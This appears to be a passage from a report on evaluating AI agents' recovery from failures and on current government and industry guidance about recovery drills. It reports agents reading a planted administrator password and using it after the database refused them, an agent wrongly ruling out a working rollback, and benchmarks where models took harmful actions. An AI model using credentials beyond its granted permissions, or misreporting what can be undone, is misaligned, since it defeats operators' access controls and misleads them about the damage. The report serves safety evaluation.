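Some effects, such as the disclosure of a customer's data to a stranger, can't be undone, so it would be unfair to mark an agent down for failing to reverse them. It is fairer to judge whether the agent should have disclosed the data at all, and whether it waited for approval. But an action that seems irreversible may be reversible. The Replit agent ruled out a rollback that apparently worked, and whether a dropped table can be recovered depends on the database and its settings. Testers should therefore try to reverse an action before they excuse an agent from doing so.

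Customers use the whole system, so a claim about its reliability has to include the platform. A developer might argue that recovery is the platform's job and shouldn't count against the agent. That is a good reason not to rank models by recovery. For example, the gain in UndoBench when Sah and colleagues made every service remove duplicates shouldn't be credited to the model. Testers can separate the contributions of the model and the platform by changing one part at a time, as Sah and colleagues did.

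The agent's conduct matters even on a good platform, because an agent with enough access can damage the platform's protections. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave agents limited permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents read the password and used it, mostly after the database had rejected one of their requests. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. These agents were trying to make ordinary changes, such as altering a table, but the same behaviour could give an agent access to backups, as the token at PocketOS did.

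Li's results suggest that better models, which others expect to solve the problem, may largely do so for faults that an immediate check can settle, but not for late requests and duplicate deliveries. A better model would also still need a backup to restore from.

Larger models also don't always recover better. On the tasks that both small Llama models could do, the 8-billion-parameter model recovered 44.5% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter model 54.2%, although the difference could be due to chance. Kaya and colleagues also cite SABER, a test of coding agents in which every model took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases, with little change between 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. That result is about causing harm rather than repairing it, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models will be better at recovery.

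The most practical objection is that recovery drills take too much time and effort. This is true of exercises on the scale of Google's and runtimes as slow as Xu's, but many drills are quick to run. Kaya and colleagues' agent trials took 26 seconds on average with small models, so running 299 of them one after another would take just over two hours. Designing enough different situations is harder, because somebody has to think of the faults and work out the right final state for each. A team with little time could start with the actions that would do the most harm.

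### Guidance for deployed agents

Current guidance often asks for recovery plans, and some of it asks for drills. It is less clear about what a drill should check.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, part of its design advice for agents, gives the most specific guidance. AWS recommends that teams set a recovery time objective for each kind of failure, test it regularly, and run quarterly fault injection outside production. It lists "Never testing recovery procedures under realistic failure conditions" as a common mistake. But the guidance focuses on keeping the service available. It recommends compensating transactions but doesn't include checking the affected records afterwards, so a team could follow it, restore service within the target time, and still leave a customer charged twice.

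AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* describes five levels of maturity. Level four adds checking that outputs are as good after a recovery as before, and only level five adds testing fallback paths alongside the main ones. By this scale alone, a company could reach level three with saved workflow stages and well-organised retries but no tested fallback.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It asks organisations to classify an agent's actions partly by reversibility, and to require human approval for the most consequential ones, such as deleting critical records. It says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The guidance also calls for a rollback mechanism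 that returns the system to known good agent behaviour, but this doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as payments. The agencies don't ask organisations to test this rollback. They do ask them to test their procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but those tests wouldn't necessarily cover an ordinary failure such as a lost confirmation.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends drills and simulations that include recovery. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though some may also apply to companies that deploy them. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and breaks its operator's limits. A duplicate charge from a payment the agent was told to make would probably fall outside this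 scope. The one practice under "Recover" is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work, which is different from restoring a customer's data.

More detailed standards are still being developed. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative, which NIST launched in February, as under deliberation. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, which already includes backup and restore tests, to AI. In October 2026, the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals, and an outline was available only for predictive AI, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's new term for AI. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of its incident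 response guidelines as future work.

DORA's annual recovery tests already apply to European banks, whether a person or an agent changes their records.
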